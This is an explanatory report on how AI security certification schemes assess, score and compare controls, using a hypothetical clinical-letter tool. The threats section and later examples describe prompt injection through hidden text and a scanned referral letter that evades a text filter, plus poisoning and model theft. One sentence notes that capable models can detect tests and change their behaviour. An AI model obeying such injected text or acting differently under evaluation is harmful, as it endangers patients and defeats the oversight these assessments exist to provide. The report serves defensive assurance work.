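# Designing certification schemes for AI security controls across sectors and organisation sizes

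## What does an AI security certificate say, and who stands behind it?

An AI security certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation meets stated requirements for protecting its AI systems from attack, theft and misuse. Hospitals, banks, insurers and government departments ask for these certificates when they buy software that uses AI. Several schemes were issuing them by late 2026. Their assessors check quite different things, so two certificates with similar names can be based on very different assessments.

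A hypothetical company of fifteen people sells hospitals a tool for drafting clinical letters. The tool uses a generative model (a model that writes new text in reply to a request), which the company rents from a large provider. When a doctor asks for a letter, the tool fetches the patient's record and passes it to the model with the request. The company has never trained a model, but it handles some of the most sensitive data a hospital holds, and the hospital has to decide whether to allow this.

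### Why buyers want one

The hospital can judge the letters from a demonstration, but it can't see how the company's staff look after their passwords or whether anyone tried to trick the tool before it went on sale. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in 1970 using second-hand cars. The seller knows which cars are bad ("lemons") but the buyer doesn't, so the good cars disappear from sale.

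Suppose, for example, that a hospital would pay £100,000 a year for a secure letter tool and £60,000 for an insecure one, and believes that half the sellers are careless about security. It can't tell which half, so it offers the average, £80,000. A careful seller whose costs are £90,000 has to leave the market or stop spending on security. Once the hospital works this out, it expects only insecure tools and offers £60,000. The hospital and the careful seller don't make a deal, although both would have gained from one at £95,000.

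*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pattern holds among buyers of AI, who discount every claim equally because careful and careless firms use the same marketing language. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, not hospitals, and the paper itself proposes a new certification. Still, hospital procurement offices are probably not much better at assessing these risks.

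Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for sellers to publish more about their systems. A firm that documents its weaknesses reveals them to regulators, litigants and competitors, a risk that other firms avoid by keeping quiet. Buyers would also still have to take the seller's word for what it publishes.

An outside check gets round the problem only if careless sellers find it harder to pass than careful ones do. If both can pass with the same fee and the same two weeks of paperwork, the hospital still can't tell them apart, and every tool costs a little more.

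Buyers and regulators already rely on such checks. *10 questions to ask health tech AI vendors before signing*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises buyers to ask in the tender which HITRUST certification a vendor holds. HITRUST is a US body that writes security requirements and certifies organisations against them. In Maryland, 14 registered health information exchanges (networks for sharing patient records) must show the state that they protect those records. According to the Maryland Health Care Commission (2024), 71% of them did so with a SOC 2 report, 36% with HITRUST and 29% with an ISO certificate, and some submitted more than one. Part of the pressure comes from breaches involving suppliers. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that a third party was involved in 48% of breaches.

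### What the buyer receives

In a sample certification letter for an imaginary firm, Chinstrap Penguin, Inc., HITRUST states that the firm reached a minimum score on requirement statements specific to AI security. Each requirement statement describes a control (a safeguard that reduces a security risk) in terms an assessor can test. An external assessor validated the scores, and HITRUST reviewed the assessment. The certification covers a stated scope and lasts one year on certain conditions, including that no security event has given anyone unauthorised access to the assessed environment. If a condition isn't met, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certification.

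The certificate shows that particular systems were assessed against a particular list of controls on a particular date, which is a much weaker claim than "this product is secure". The scope is worth checking first. If the letter company certifies its drafting tool and later adds a module that books appointments, the hospital can't assume that anyone has examined the module.

People in the trade also use "certified" loosely, for three different things. In the strict sense, it means an outside body has found that the organisation meets the requirements. A SOC 2 report, the document American software buyers ask for most often, is an attestation: an accountant examines an organisation's controls against fairly flexible criteria and writes an opinion on them. Nobody issues a pass certificate, and a company can give customers a report that lists failed controls, so the hospital has to read it.

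With a self-assessment, the organisation makes the statement itself and nobody outside checks it. STAR for AI, a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), offers this as its first level. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 fills in a questionnaire on how its service implements the Alliance's list of AI controls. Software can then validate the answers, which earns the company a further badge. At Level 2, an independent assessor carries out the assessment. The Alliance says openly that Level 1 involves no outside audit, but it also calls the validated version a "Level 1 certification". A hospital that sees only that phrase could easily think the system itself had been examined, when software had only checked the questionnaire answers.

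### The chain behind the certificate

A hospital that accepts a certificate relies on several parties it has no direct dealings with. The chain of these parties is longest for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

The scheme owner writes the requirements and the rules for assessment. Here the scheme owners are the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and ISO itself certifies nobody. The assessors are certification bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which carry out the audits. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the assessors are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies have had AI-specific rules for these checks only since 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes these rules as additions to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management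 systems* lists the skills an audit requires: technical AI knowledge, auditing, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry. Few individuals have all of these, so most audits will presumably need a team.

The letter company is the certified organisation and supplies the evidence. The hospital is a relying party, meaning it acts on the result. An insurer that prices a policy based on the certificate is also a relying party, as is a regulator that accepts the certificate as proof of compliance.

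Other schemes combine several of these roles in one organisation. HITRUST describes itself as a certification body, an accreditation body for assessors and a harmoniser of standards. Only firms that it has trained and authorised may assess, according to HITRUST's *External Assessors*, and HITRUST then reviews their work and issues the certificate. AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents, works similarly. According to the security executive Lenny Zeltser, the scheme's owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), accredits the auditors, and the vendor picks one of them. Combining roles lets one organisation see every assessment and correct an assessor who scores too leniently, but the hospital then has to trust that organisation in every role.

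Chains like these take years to build. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), drew on interviews with experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because it needs agreed standards and assessment methods. In July 2023, CDEI thought voluntary AI schemes might not yet be developed enough to communicate trust. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval at the time, and ISO published it that December.

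### Threats that ordinary schemes miss

A conventional security assessor mostly asks who can get into a system and what they could do once inside. Those questions still matter for AI, which runs on ordinary servers, but some attacks on AI come in text the system is supposed to read. When HITRUST launched its AI certification, it conceded that existing frameworks, including its own, did not cover such threats comprehensively. Its specification lists 13 threats, some new and some older ones that AI makes worse.

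Prompt injection is the best known of the new attacks. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. A referral letter from outside the hospital might contain an instruction in white type to leave a drug allergy out of the model's summary. The attacker needs no password, and there may be no software flaw to patch.

Poisoning happens earlier. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and in model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself. Either can introduce a fault that appears only much later. The letter company rents its model and can't inspect how the provider trained it, so it has little defence beyond choosing its supplier well.

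Model theft can mean copying the files that hold a model, or asking the model enough questions to build an imitation from its answers. The questioning looks a lot like heavy use by a paying customer. In the letter company's case, model theft is mostly the provider's concern.

A generative model can disclose sensitive data in its output, for instance by putting one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter. An access check does not detect this leakage, because the doctor who receives the letter was authorised to log in.

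The last risk is what HITRUST calls excessive agency. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through other software, such as sending messages or changing records, and an agent with more power than its job needs can turn a small error into a large one. If the letter tool can only draft, a successful prompt injection produces a bad draft, which a doctor may well catch. If it can also send letters and edit the patient's record, the harm may happen before any doctor looks. HITRUST's 2026 threat findings include data theft through an agent's tools among the risks.

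### Three things an assessor can examine

An assessor can look at how an organisation manages its AI, the controls around one system, or how that system behaves under attack.

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the first kind. It is a management-system standard that sets requirements for the policies, roles and review cycles by which an organisation runs its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, shared with the older information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, that impact too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then examines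 whether it works in practice. According to Dhiman, the standard governs the organisation's processes, not any specific system. It leaves context, contract or law to determine which risks are unacceptable.

HITRUST's AI certification is of the second kind. The assessor checks a system already in use against up to 44 AI-specific requirement statements, including ones on who can access the model, whether the organisation logs and filters inputs and outputs, and whether a human can intervene. The certification doesn't cover ethics, privacy, transparency or how the customer's own staff use the system.

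For the third kind, somebody has to attack the system and record what happens. AIUC-1 combines this testing with a review of controls. Sensiba, an accountancy firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing.

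The white-type referral letter shows that a buyer can infer little from one kind of examination about the results of the others. Suppose the letter company has a sound AI policy, a named person responsible for AI risk, and a register that lists prompt injection with an owner and a review date. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could find all of this in good order. Suppose the company has also installed a filter that screens incoming text for hidden instructions, and can produce the configuration and logs. An assessor of controls could pass that too. Then a tester uploads the referral letter as a scanned image. The filter reads only typed text, but the model also reads the scan and leaves the allergy out of the summary. Neither of the first two assessors did a bad job, since they had no reason to try a scanned image.

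Good test results don't show that the controls are sound, either. The tool might resist every test prompt in March while anyone who guesses an old administrator password can get in, or while nobody at the company has the job of retesting when the provider replaces the model in April. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that tests of behaviour capture a single moment, and that capable models can increasingly detect a test and change how they behave. They also warn against testing a model in isolation, since its effects depend on the access controls, procedures and safeguards around it. The hospital therefore learns little about the letter tool from a good result for the rented model.

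Scheme owners tend to blur these distinctions in their own favour. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* contrasts HITRUST with ISO/IEC 42001 this way: "Governance shows intent; HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." This undersells ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors check that the management system operates, and it claims more for HITRUST than an assessment of controls can deliver, as the scanned letter shows. Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba is right about this, and Dhiman, who compares the standards and has no scheme to sell, reads ISO/IEC 42001 in much the same way.

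### The main schemes compared

Two of the six schemes below, SOC 2 and CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification), were not designed for AI. SOC 2 is included because buyers ask AI vendors for it anyway. CMMC is the Pentagon's scheme for its contractors, many of which are small firms. In the HITRUST row, e1, i1 and r2 are HITRUST's general security assessments, from lightest to most thorough. A company can add the AI certification to any of them or take it alone, an option HITRUST announced in May 2026 in *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*. The AIUC-1 terms come from *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents and holds the certificate.

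| Scheme | What it examines | Who assesses | How long it lasts | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system for AI | An accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The audit report is private; the certification body confirms a certificate's status on request |
| HITRUST AI Security | Controls around a deployed AI system | A firm that HITRUST authorises; HITRUST reviews and certifies | One year with an e1 or i1, two years with an r2 | Private by default; the organisation may open a summary page but must approve every report download |
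| STAR for AI | Controls around an AI service | Level 1: the company itself, with an optional software check. Level 2: an independent assessor | No single term; Level 2 builds on an ISO certificate or SOC 2 report that has its own cycle | Yes, as a listing in a public registry |
| AIUC-1 | Controls around an AI agent, and its behaviour under attack | An auditor that AIUC accredits | 12 months, with new tests at least every three | Buyers should ask the vendor for the latest test evidence, Zeltser advises |
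| SOC 2 (attestation) | An organisation's general controls; AI only where the scope includes it | An independent accountancy firm | No expiry date; buyers usually expect a new report each year | No; the company shares the report in confidence |
| CMMC | Controls that protect US defence information; not specific to AI | Depending on the level: the contractor itself, an authorised outside assessor or the government | One year at Level 1, three years at Levels 2 and 3 with a yearly affirmation | No; the results stay in government systems |

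A firm that only rents its model can still apply for HITRUST's AI certificate if it has an AI system of its own. In HITRUST's examples, a software vendor that builds OpenAI's GPT-4o into its product, without doing any training itself, counts as an AI provider and can certify. A job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand can't, because it has only an AI-assisted process. By that rule, the letter company can certify its tool, but the hospital can't certify its doctors' use of it.

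## How can different assessors reach the same verdict?

If two firms assessed the letter company's drafting tool in the same month and one passed it while the other failed it, the hospital would learn more from the certificate about the choice of assessor than about the tool. Scheme owners try to prevent this by writing requirements that leave little to interpret, prescribing tests and sample sizes, scoring findings by a fixed rule, restricting who may assess, and checking finished assessments. HITRUST does all of these, so its AI certification is a good example for examining how much agreement such rules can produce.

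### From one requirement to a score

HITRUST splits the task of understanding threats to a company's AI into five evaluative elements, and an assessor can answer yes or no to each. The company must identify AI-specific threats (1) before it deploys a new model, (2) at least every six months after that, and (3) when a security incident affects the system. It must also keep a threat register that (4) describes each threat and (5) names the part of the system concerned, such as the training data or the model. If the company simply had to "understand the threats to its AI", every assessor would have to decide what counts as understanding.

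The assessor then looks at the same five elements at up to five maturity levels:

- **Policy:** do the company's rules make each element compulsory?
- **Procedure:** do its instructions explain how to carry out each one, in enough detail for a qualified person to follow?
- **Implemented:** do staff actually do it? HITRUST suggests taking a sample from the threat register, checking that the entries are complete, and confirming the dates of the reviews.
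- **Measured:** does the company check for itself that the control works, for instance by calculating what share of its AI threats the register documents correctly?
- **Managed:** does it follow up the problems that those checks turn up?

The assessor turns the answers into ratings using a grid from HITRUST (2023). The grid combines coverage, the share of elements the company meets, with strength, which at the Implemented level means the share of systems in scope where the company applies the control. The letter company has only one system in scope, so only coverage affects its Implemented score. Meeting 90% or more of the elements earns full points, 66–89% earns three quarters, 33–65% half, 11–32% a quarter, and anything less earns nothing. An unwritten policy earns a quarter at best, even if everybody follows it, which disadvantages a fifteen-person firm whose staff share rules by talking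 to each other.

The levels are weighted 15, 20, 40, 10 and 15 points, according to Vanta, which sells compliance software. Wolf & Company, an accountancy firm, gives the same figures for policy and procedure. The letter company might score as follows.

| Level (points available) | What the assessor finds | Share of points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (15) | A written policy covers all five elements | 100% | 15 |
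| Procedure (20) | Written instructions cover four elements but leave out incidents | 75% | 15 |
| Implemented (40) | Staff carry out four elements, but nobody reviewed the threats before a new model came into use in April | 75% | 30 |
| Measured (10) | The person who keeps the register checks it once a year and records the result | 25% | 2.5 |
| Managed (15) | The company has no process for following up problems | 0% | 0 |
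| **Total (100)** | | | **62.5** |

A company that had no security incidents in a year has no incident review for the assessor to inspect. HITRUST lets the assessor give full credit in this case, but only after checking something like the incident log rather than taking the company's word for it.

Even so, two assessors who read the same requirement and see the same register could give different Implemented scores, because the score depends on how they read one word. The company rents its model, and in April the provider replaced it without the company changing anything. One assessor might reason that the company should have reviewed the threats before a new model went into use. Another might reason that the provider deployed the model, not the company, and award all 40 points, which brings the total to 72.5.

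### The pass marks

How much that disagreement matters depends on the pass mark, which depends on the general security assessment the company takes alongside the AI one. The e1 has 44 requirement statements on basic security, and the i1 has 182, including all of the e1's. For the r2, HITRUST generates a longer list from a questionnaire about the organisation's risks, and the r2's baseline includes every i1 requirement. The AI requirements are added to whichever assessment the company takes. All 44 AI requirements would apply to the letter tool because it uses a generative model and feeds it confidential records.

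The AI assessment is called ai1 when taken with an e1 or i1, and the assessor scores only the Implemented level. It is called ai2 when taken with an r2. Tevora's *Building Trust in AI* explains that the ai2 uses all five levels, although a company may leave out Measured and Managed. HITRUST awards the ai1 certificate for an average of at least 83 across the AI requirements, and the ai2 certificate for at least 62. If a company takes the AI and general assessments together but fails the general one, it gets a report on its AI controls but no AI certificate.

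Averaging reduces the effect of disputes like the one about April. In an ai1, the letter company's threat requirement scores either 75 or 100, and with 44 requirements the difference moves the average by less than 0.6 of a point. Two assessors will reach opposite verdicts only if the company is close to the pass mark, or if one of them is more lenient throughout.

Because the score is an average, a company can also pass with serious gaps. A company with perfect scores on 37 requirements and zero on the other seven averages 84 and passes the ai1. Input filtering could be one of the seven. The gaps normally appear in the full report, so a hospital concerned about prompt injection should ask for that report as well as the certification letter.

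The lower pass mark for ai2 also means that good paperwork can make up for weaker practice on the AI requirements. A company with full marks for policies and procedures already has 35 points and needs only 27 of the 40 for implementation, or 67.5%. In an ai1 it would need 83%. If every requirement scored like the one in the table, the letter company would just pass the AI part of an ai2 and would fail an ai1. The ai2 is still the more demanding certificate overall, because the r2 assessment it builds on is much bigger and includes a further check after a year.

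### Samples and dates

Two assessors can apply the same test and still disagree because they looked at different days or records. HITRUST therefore sets minimum sample sizes. For manual controls, the assessor examines at least 25 days if staff carry out the control daily, five weeks if weekly, and two months if monthly. For controls performed as needed, such as approving changes, the assessor takes 25 items from a population of 250 or more, 10% of a population between 50 and 249, and at least three items from a smaller one.

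These samples are small enough for chance to affect the result. If staff skip a daily check one day in twenty, a random sample of 25 days will miss every lapse a little over a quarter of the time. Two assessors who draw separate samples will disagree roughly 40% of the time about whether there were any lapses. Larger samples would reduce this disagreement but cost more.

HITRUST also controls where the sample comes from. An assessor checking whether every computer has anti-virus software mustn't pick computers from the anti-virus program's own list, since every computer on it has the software. The same problem arises with AI controls. An assessor checking whether the letter company reviewed threats before each new model should start from a record of model changes, because the threat register may list only the models that someone remembered to add.

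Timing rules stop a company from making changes just before the assessment. A new control must have run for 90 days before an assessor may test it, and a new policy must have been in force for 60. The assessor must finish all testing within 90 days. Interviews alone are never enough evidence.

The rule that one test and a configuration check are enough for an automated control makes sense for a control that rejects short passwords, because it will reject the next short password too. It makes much less sense for a filter that uses a language model to spot hidden instructions. The filter may catch one attack and later miss a slightly reworded version, so an assessor who sees it block a single attack has learned very little about whether it will block others. HITRUST notes that the randomness of generative AI challenges established ways of testing software.

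### Who may assess, and who reviews the result

HITRUST requires an assessor firm to employ at least five people who have passed its practitioner exam and two who have also passed its exam for quality reviewers. Practitioners must do at least half the work on each assessment. The quality reviewer cannot have any other role in the assessment, and nobody can take part if they helped set up or run the assessed company's controls in the previous 12 months.

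The rules on AI expertise are less strict. Guidelines from HITRUST's working group of assessors recommend that the team as a whole understand model types, attacks on AI, the relevant laws and the client's industry. The group recommended no particular AI qualification because it thought the subject too new. A team that has never assessed an AI system can put a letter on file explaining how it made up for its inexperience, for example through training. HITRUST's rules therefore guarantee that assessors know its method, but it is less certain that they would recognise a badly designed prompt filter.

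When the assessor has finished, an analyst at HITRUST repeats part of the work. The analyst checks whether the evidence supports the scores for a sample of requirements, with a separate sample for the AI requirements. The analyst also reviews every requirement that the company has marked as not applicable, and can propose a different score. If there are more problems than usual, a more senior team takes over. HITRUST also introduced 30 automated quality checks at the end of 2019, according to BDO's *HITRUST CSF Assurance Program Updates*.

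Central review probably does more for consistency than any of the other rules, since the same reviewers check the work of assessors from different firms. HITRUST could settle the April question once and apply the answer to everybody. But the reviewers work from the evidence the assessor collected, so they can correct a generous score much more easily than they can notice that a test was never run.

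### SOC 2 lets the company choose its controls

A SOC 2 audit begins with the company's own description of its system and list of controls. The auditor tests those controls against general criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only the security criteria are compulsory, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

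One of the security criteria requires the company to identify and analyse the risks to its objectives, which is similar to HITRUST's requirement on threats but much broader. The letter company might meet it with a quarterly review of a register that includes prompt injection and leakage between patients. A competitor might meet it with an annual risk assessment that covers laptops, cloud hosting and the office. If both companies do what they said they would, both can receive a clean report. The competitor's auditor has to judge whether the listed controls are suitable, and a good auditor may well ask about prompt injection, but the criteria don't mention it. The hospital could then have two clean reports when only one of the auditors has looked at any AI risks.

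The usual reply is that this flexibility is intended, because it lets the same criteria work for a payroll bureau, a data centre and an AI start-up without being rewritten whenever a new technology appears. A fixed list can fit badly. For example, HITRUST's requirement to review AI threats every six months also applies to rule-based systems, so the owner of a drug-dose calculator that hasn't changed in years must keep reviewing the threats to it. A Type 2 report also lists the controls and the auditor's tests, so a careful reader can see what the auditor examined.

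This is a good answer for a bank with a team that reads such reports. It is a weaker one for a hospital with sixty suppliers and one security officer, who will probably check that the opinion is clean and file the report. SOC 2 leaves the work of comparing companies to the reader. (Some SOC 2 audits are also simply poor, which is a separate problem.)

### Rules for the auditors of management systems

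An ISO/IEC 42001 audit also starts from the company's own assessment of its AI risks. ISO/IEC 42006 makes these audits more alike by setting rules for the bodies that carry them out, but ISO/IEC 42001 still has no list of test procedures like HITRUST's. So two well-qualified auditors can still differ on how thorough a risk assessment has to be.

STAR for AI adds a common list of controls, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Under the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), a certification body assesses the company against this matrix as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit, so auditors from different bodies should at least cover the same subjects. The requirements supplement ISO/IEC 42006 and its information security counterpart, ISO/IEC 27006-1.

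The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) also introduces a maturity model, which auditors use to score how well a company implements and manages each control area. The company can see from its scores where to improve, which it couldn't from a pass alone. But auditors also have more room to disagree, because they choose between several levels instead of two.

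### How often do assessors agree?

None of the scheme owners discussed here appears to have published a figure for how often assessors agree. HITRUST must already have much of the data, because its analysts repeat part of every assessment and could count how often they change a score. Any scheme owner could also give the same evidence to two assessors and compare the results.

In a small test outside the schemes, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had two assessors separately score 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects. Conditions were about as favourable for agreement as they could be, because both assessors used the same frozen copy of each project, the same list of files that counted as evidence, and a scale from 0 to 3 with a description for every level. For example, for limits on how often users may query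 a model, 0 meant no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit per customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour.

The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were one level apart in 11 of the other 12. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.41. With partial credit for near misses, it rose to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how generous the credit was.

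Agreement looks a little weaker in the individual scores than in the summary. In half of the 18 agreements, both assessors found no sign of the control. They agreed on only 9 of the 21 cases where at least one of them found something. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a zero, so they differed over whether the control existed. Two assessors and 30 scores are too few for firm conclusions, and trained assessors with a central reviewer might agree more often. But these two didn't have to choose samples or interview anyone, which would have given them more chances to differ.

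The disagreements clustered where a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed it in operation. For example, a page might say that the developers scan their code for vulnerabilities, but the project has no configuration that runs the scan. One assessor gives credit for the description while the other wants proof. A scheme owner can prevent many of these disagreements by stating which evidence earns which score. When a case stayed unclear after both assessors had looked again, Huang and colleagues used the lower score.

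### Automating the verdict

Huang and colleagues designed their framework so that only the scoring requires judgement. A person scores the controls, and software then calculates how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be, again from 0 to 3. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If a core defence against a technique is missing, the software rates the attack as fully feasible, however good the other defences are. The researchers also proved that the rules always produce a result and that strengthening a control never makes the result worse.

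Assessors who give the same scores therefore reach the same verdict. But people still assign the scores, and the 60% figure describes that step. Huang and colleagues think that differences of one level are unlikely to affect the results much. This is less reassuring when many of the differences are between zero and a higher score, since a zero can be enough to count a core defence as missing.

They also tried a stricter version of the rules that made every relevant control indispensable. All five projects in their main experiment then got the worst possible score, and kept it even after the researchers assumed large improvements to several controls. Assessors would have easily agreed on that verdict, but it didn't distinguish good projects from bad ones.

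Valid-AI-ted for AI, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched that November, also automates the reading of companies' answers. This software check, which is behind the extra badge at STAR for AI's first level, uses an AI system to score the answers for completeness, clarity and maturity of governance. It may be a useful check on carelessly completed questionnaires. However, consistent grading doesn't stop a company from writing complete and clear answers about controls that it doesn't have, which a language model can help it draft.

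HITRUST gives software a smaller role, in which compliance platforms may collect evidence directly from a company's systems. The assessor has to check that the platform queried the right system with the right settings, and may not adopt its conclusion about whether the company meets a requirement. This division of labour seems sensible given how the two Southampton assessors disagreed. Software can fetch the configuration file that proves a scan runs, while a person still decides whether the scan is adequate.

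### Systems that don't fit the list

Fixed requirements work by specifying in advance what the assessor will examine, but an unusual system may have its defences elsewhere. Suppose the letter company stops filtering incoming text and instead uses ordinary software to check every draft against the allergies in the patient's record, blocking any letter that omits one. This would catch the scanned referral letter that the filter missed, but it would get no credit under HITRUST's requirement for input filtering.

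The company could ask for an exception. A HITRUST committee considers alternative controls if the company submits a risk analysis at least 30 days before testing starts. Because one committee makes these decisions, similar companies should get similar answers. But it accepts only controls that no other requirement already covers, and HITRUST has a separate requirement for output filtering, so the request might well fail. In an ai1 assessment, the resulting zero would lower the company's average by 2.3 points, which is probably not enough to make it fail.

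Unusual risks are harder to deal with than unusual defences. If the prescribed test for the input filter uses typed text, ten assessors can follow it, agree that the filter works, and all be wrong about scanned letters. HITRUST's test procedures are a minimum, so assessors can go further. One who thinks of uploading a scan will reach a different verdict from the other nine, and a scheme that measured only agreement would count that verdict as an error.

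A scheme can include both consistent scoring and open-ended testing by keeping them separate. The score would come only from the prescribed tests, so that it means the same thing whoever does the assessment. The assessor would also spend a fixed number of hours looking for problems the tests don't cover, and would report what they tried and what they found. These reports would differ between assessors, and some would be much better than others, but the hospital would find out about the scanned letter.

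## Can one set of controls serve every industry?

Suppose a bank wants the letter company's tool to draft replies to complaints, and a government department wants it for letters about benefits. The software would be almost the same, but a list of requirements that suits the hospital may not suit the bank or the department.

A scheme owner could write one catalogue of controls for all three customers, or a common core with an overlay for each industry, a set of additions and changes to that core. Or each industry could keep its own scheme. The owners of separate schemes can reduce duplication with a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's controls to another's. They can also accept each other's certificates, which goes further and is called mutual recognition.

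### What each design costs a supplier

Suppose, as an invented example, that three industries each need 100 requirements, 70 shared by all three and 30 unique to that industry. A catalogue covering all three would have 70 + 3 × 30 = 160 requirements. An organisation certified against the whole catalogue would have to meet 60 requirements that its industry doesn't need.

| Design | Requirements to pass, selling to hospitals only | Requirements to pass, selling to all three |
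|---|---|---|
| One catalogue, all of it compulsory | 160 | 160 |
| Common core with sector overlays | 100 | 160 |
| Separate schemes, no recognition | 100 | 300 |
| Separate schemes that recognise each other's results on the shared 70 | 100 | 160, with three sets of fees |

The single catalogue is hardest on the company that sells only to hospitals, which has to pass 60 requirements written for banks and government. The catalogue's owner could cut it to the 70 requirements that all three sectors share. Each customer would then probably send its own questionnaire about the 30 requirements specific to its sector, and nobody outside the company would check the answers.

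Separate schemes are hardest on a company that sells to every sector. Even with recognition, it deals with three assessors and three renewal dates. Overlays come out best here, partly because these figures exclude the work of writing them and keeping them consistent with each other.

### One catalogue: the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, the list behind STAR for AI, is probably the closest thing to a single catalogue. The Alliance's Marina Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first version. Seventeen domains come from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and cover subjects such as staff, data centres, encryption and logging. The new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns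 in training).

Companies choose controls based on their systems and their role. The matrix has five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, a firm that runs the platform between models and applications), cloud provider and AI customer. The letter company is an application provider, the firm it rents from is a model provider, and the hospital is an AI customer.

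The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes separate audit guidelines for these roles. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include attacks in other languages or in media other than text under the control on checking inputs. An auditor who follows these guidelines has a good reason to upload the scanned referral letter that got past the filter.

None of the roles is an industry, though. The catalogue covers industry rules mainly through a general control that requires the company to check that it complies with the laws, standards and contracts that apply to it. This keeps the catalogue at 247 controls, but it leaves the hardest sector questions to the auditor, who has to know, for example, which rules apply to a bank.

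A catalogue this size is also difficult to maintain. With 247 controls and five roles, the Cloud Security Alliance may have to write and update more than 1,200 sets of audit steps. At least one set doesn't match its control. For the matrix's control restricting which tools an AI agent may use, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list checks on whether people consented to their data being used for training and whether the provider can remove their records. An auditor could complete every step without looking at an agent's tools.

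ISO/IEC 42001 covers every industry by staying general. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 vs. HITRUST’s AI Frameworks* (2025) describes it as a standard for organisations of all sizes and industries that covers many risks beyond security. Because each organisation works from its own risk assessment, the standard rarely needs a sector version, but two certified organisations may have very different controls.

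### A core with overlays: NIST's approach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies use for their own systems. An overlay adapts that catalogue without replacing it. One control in the catalogue specifies what each log entry must contain, such as what happened, when, and which user was involved. An overlay for generative AI could add the model version, and a hospital overlay could then add the patient whose record the AI tool fetched. An assessor who knows the original control needs to learn only the additions.

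NIST's planned AI overlays are based on how an organisation uses AI, whatever its industry. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers of AI. (The project's name referred to "AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order requiring federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".) All three of the letter company's customers would presumably start from the generative AI overlay.

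That overlay doesn't exist yet. NIST aimed to publish a first draft for public comment early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the most advanced text on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. A scheme owner could copy the method now, but would have to write the AI additions itself.

NIST is also writing a higher-level Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the profile takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds what AI changes about each. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

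Some of the more than 1,400 comments bear on whether one list can suit every industry. The preliminary draft gave each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, NIST said it would prefer to drop the priorities because they differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure. An organisation that also uses a profile for its own sector could find that the two conflict. Organisations might then resolve the conflict in different ways and lose the common view of risk that profiles are meant to provide. NIST added that priorities can work well in a profile for one sector.

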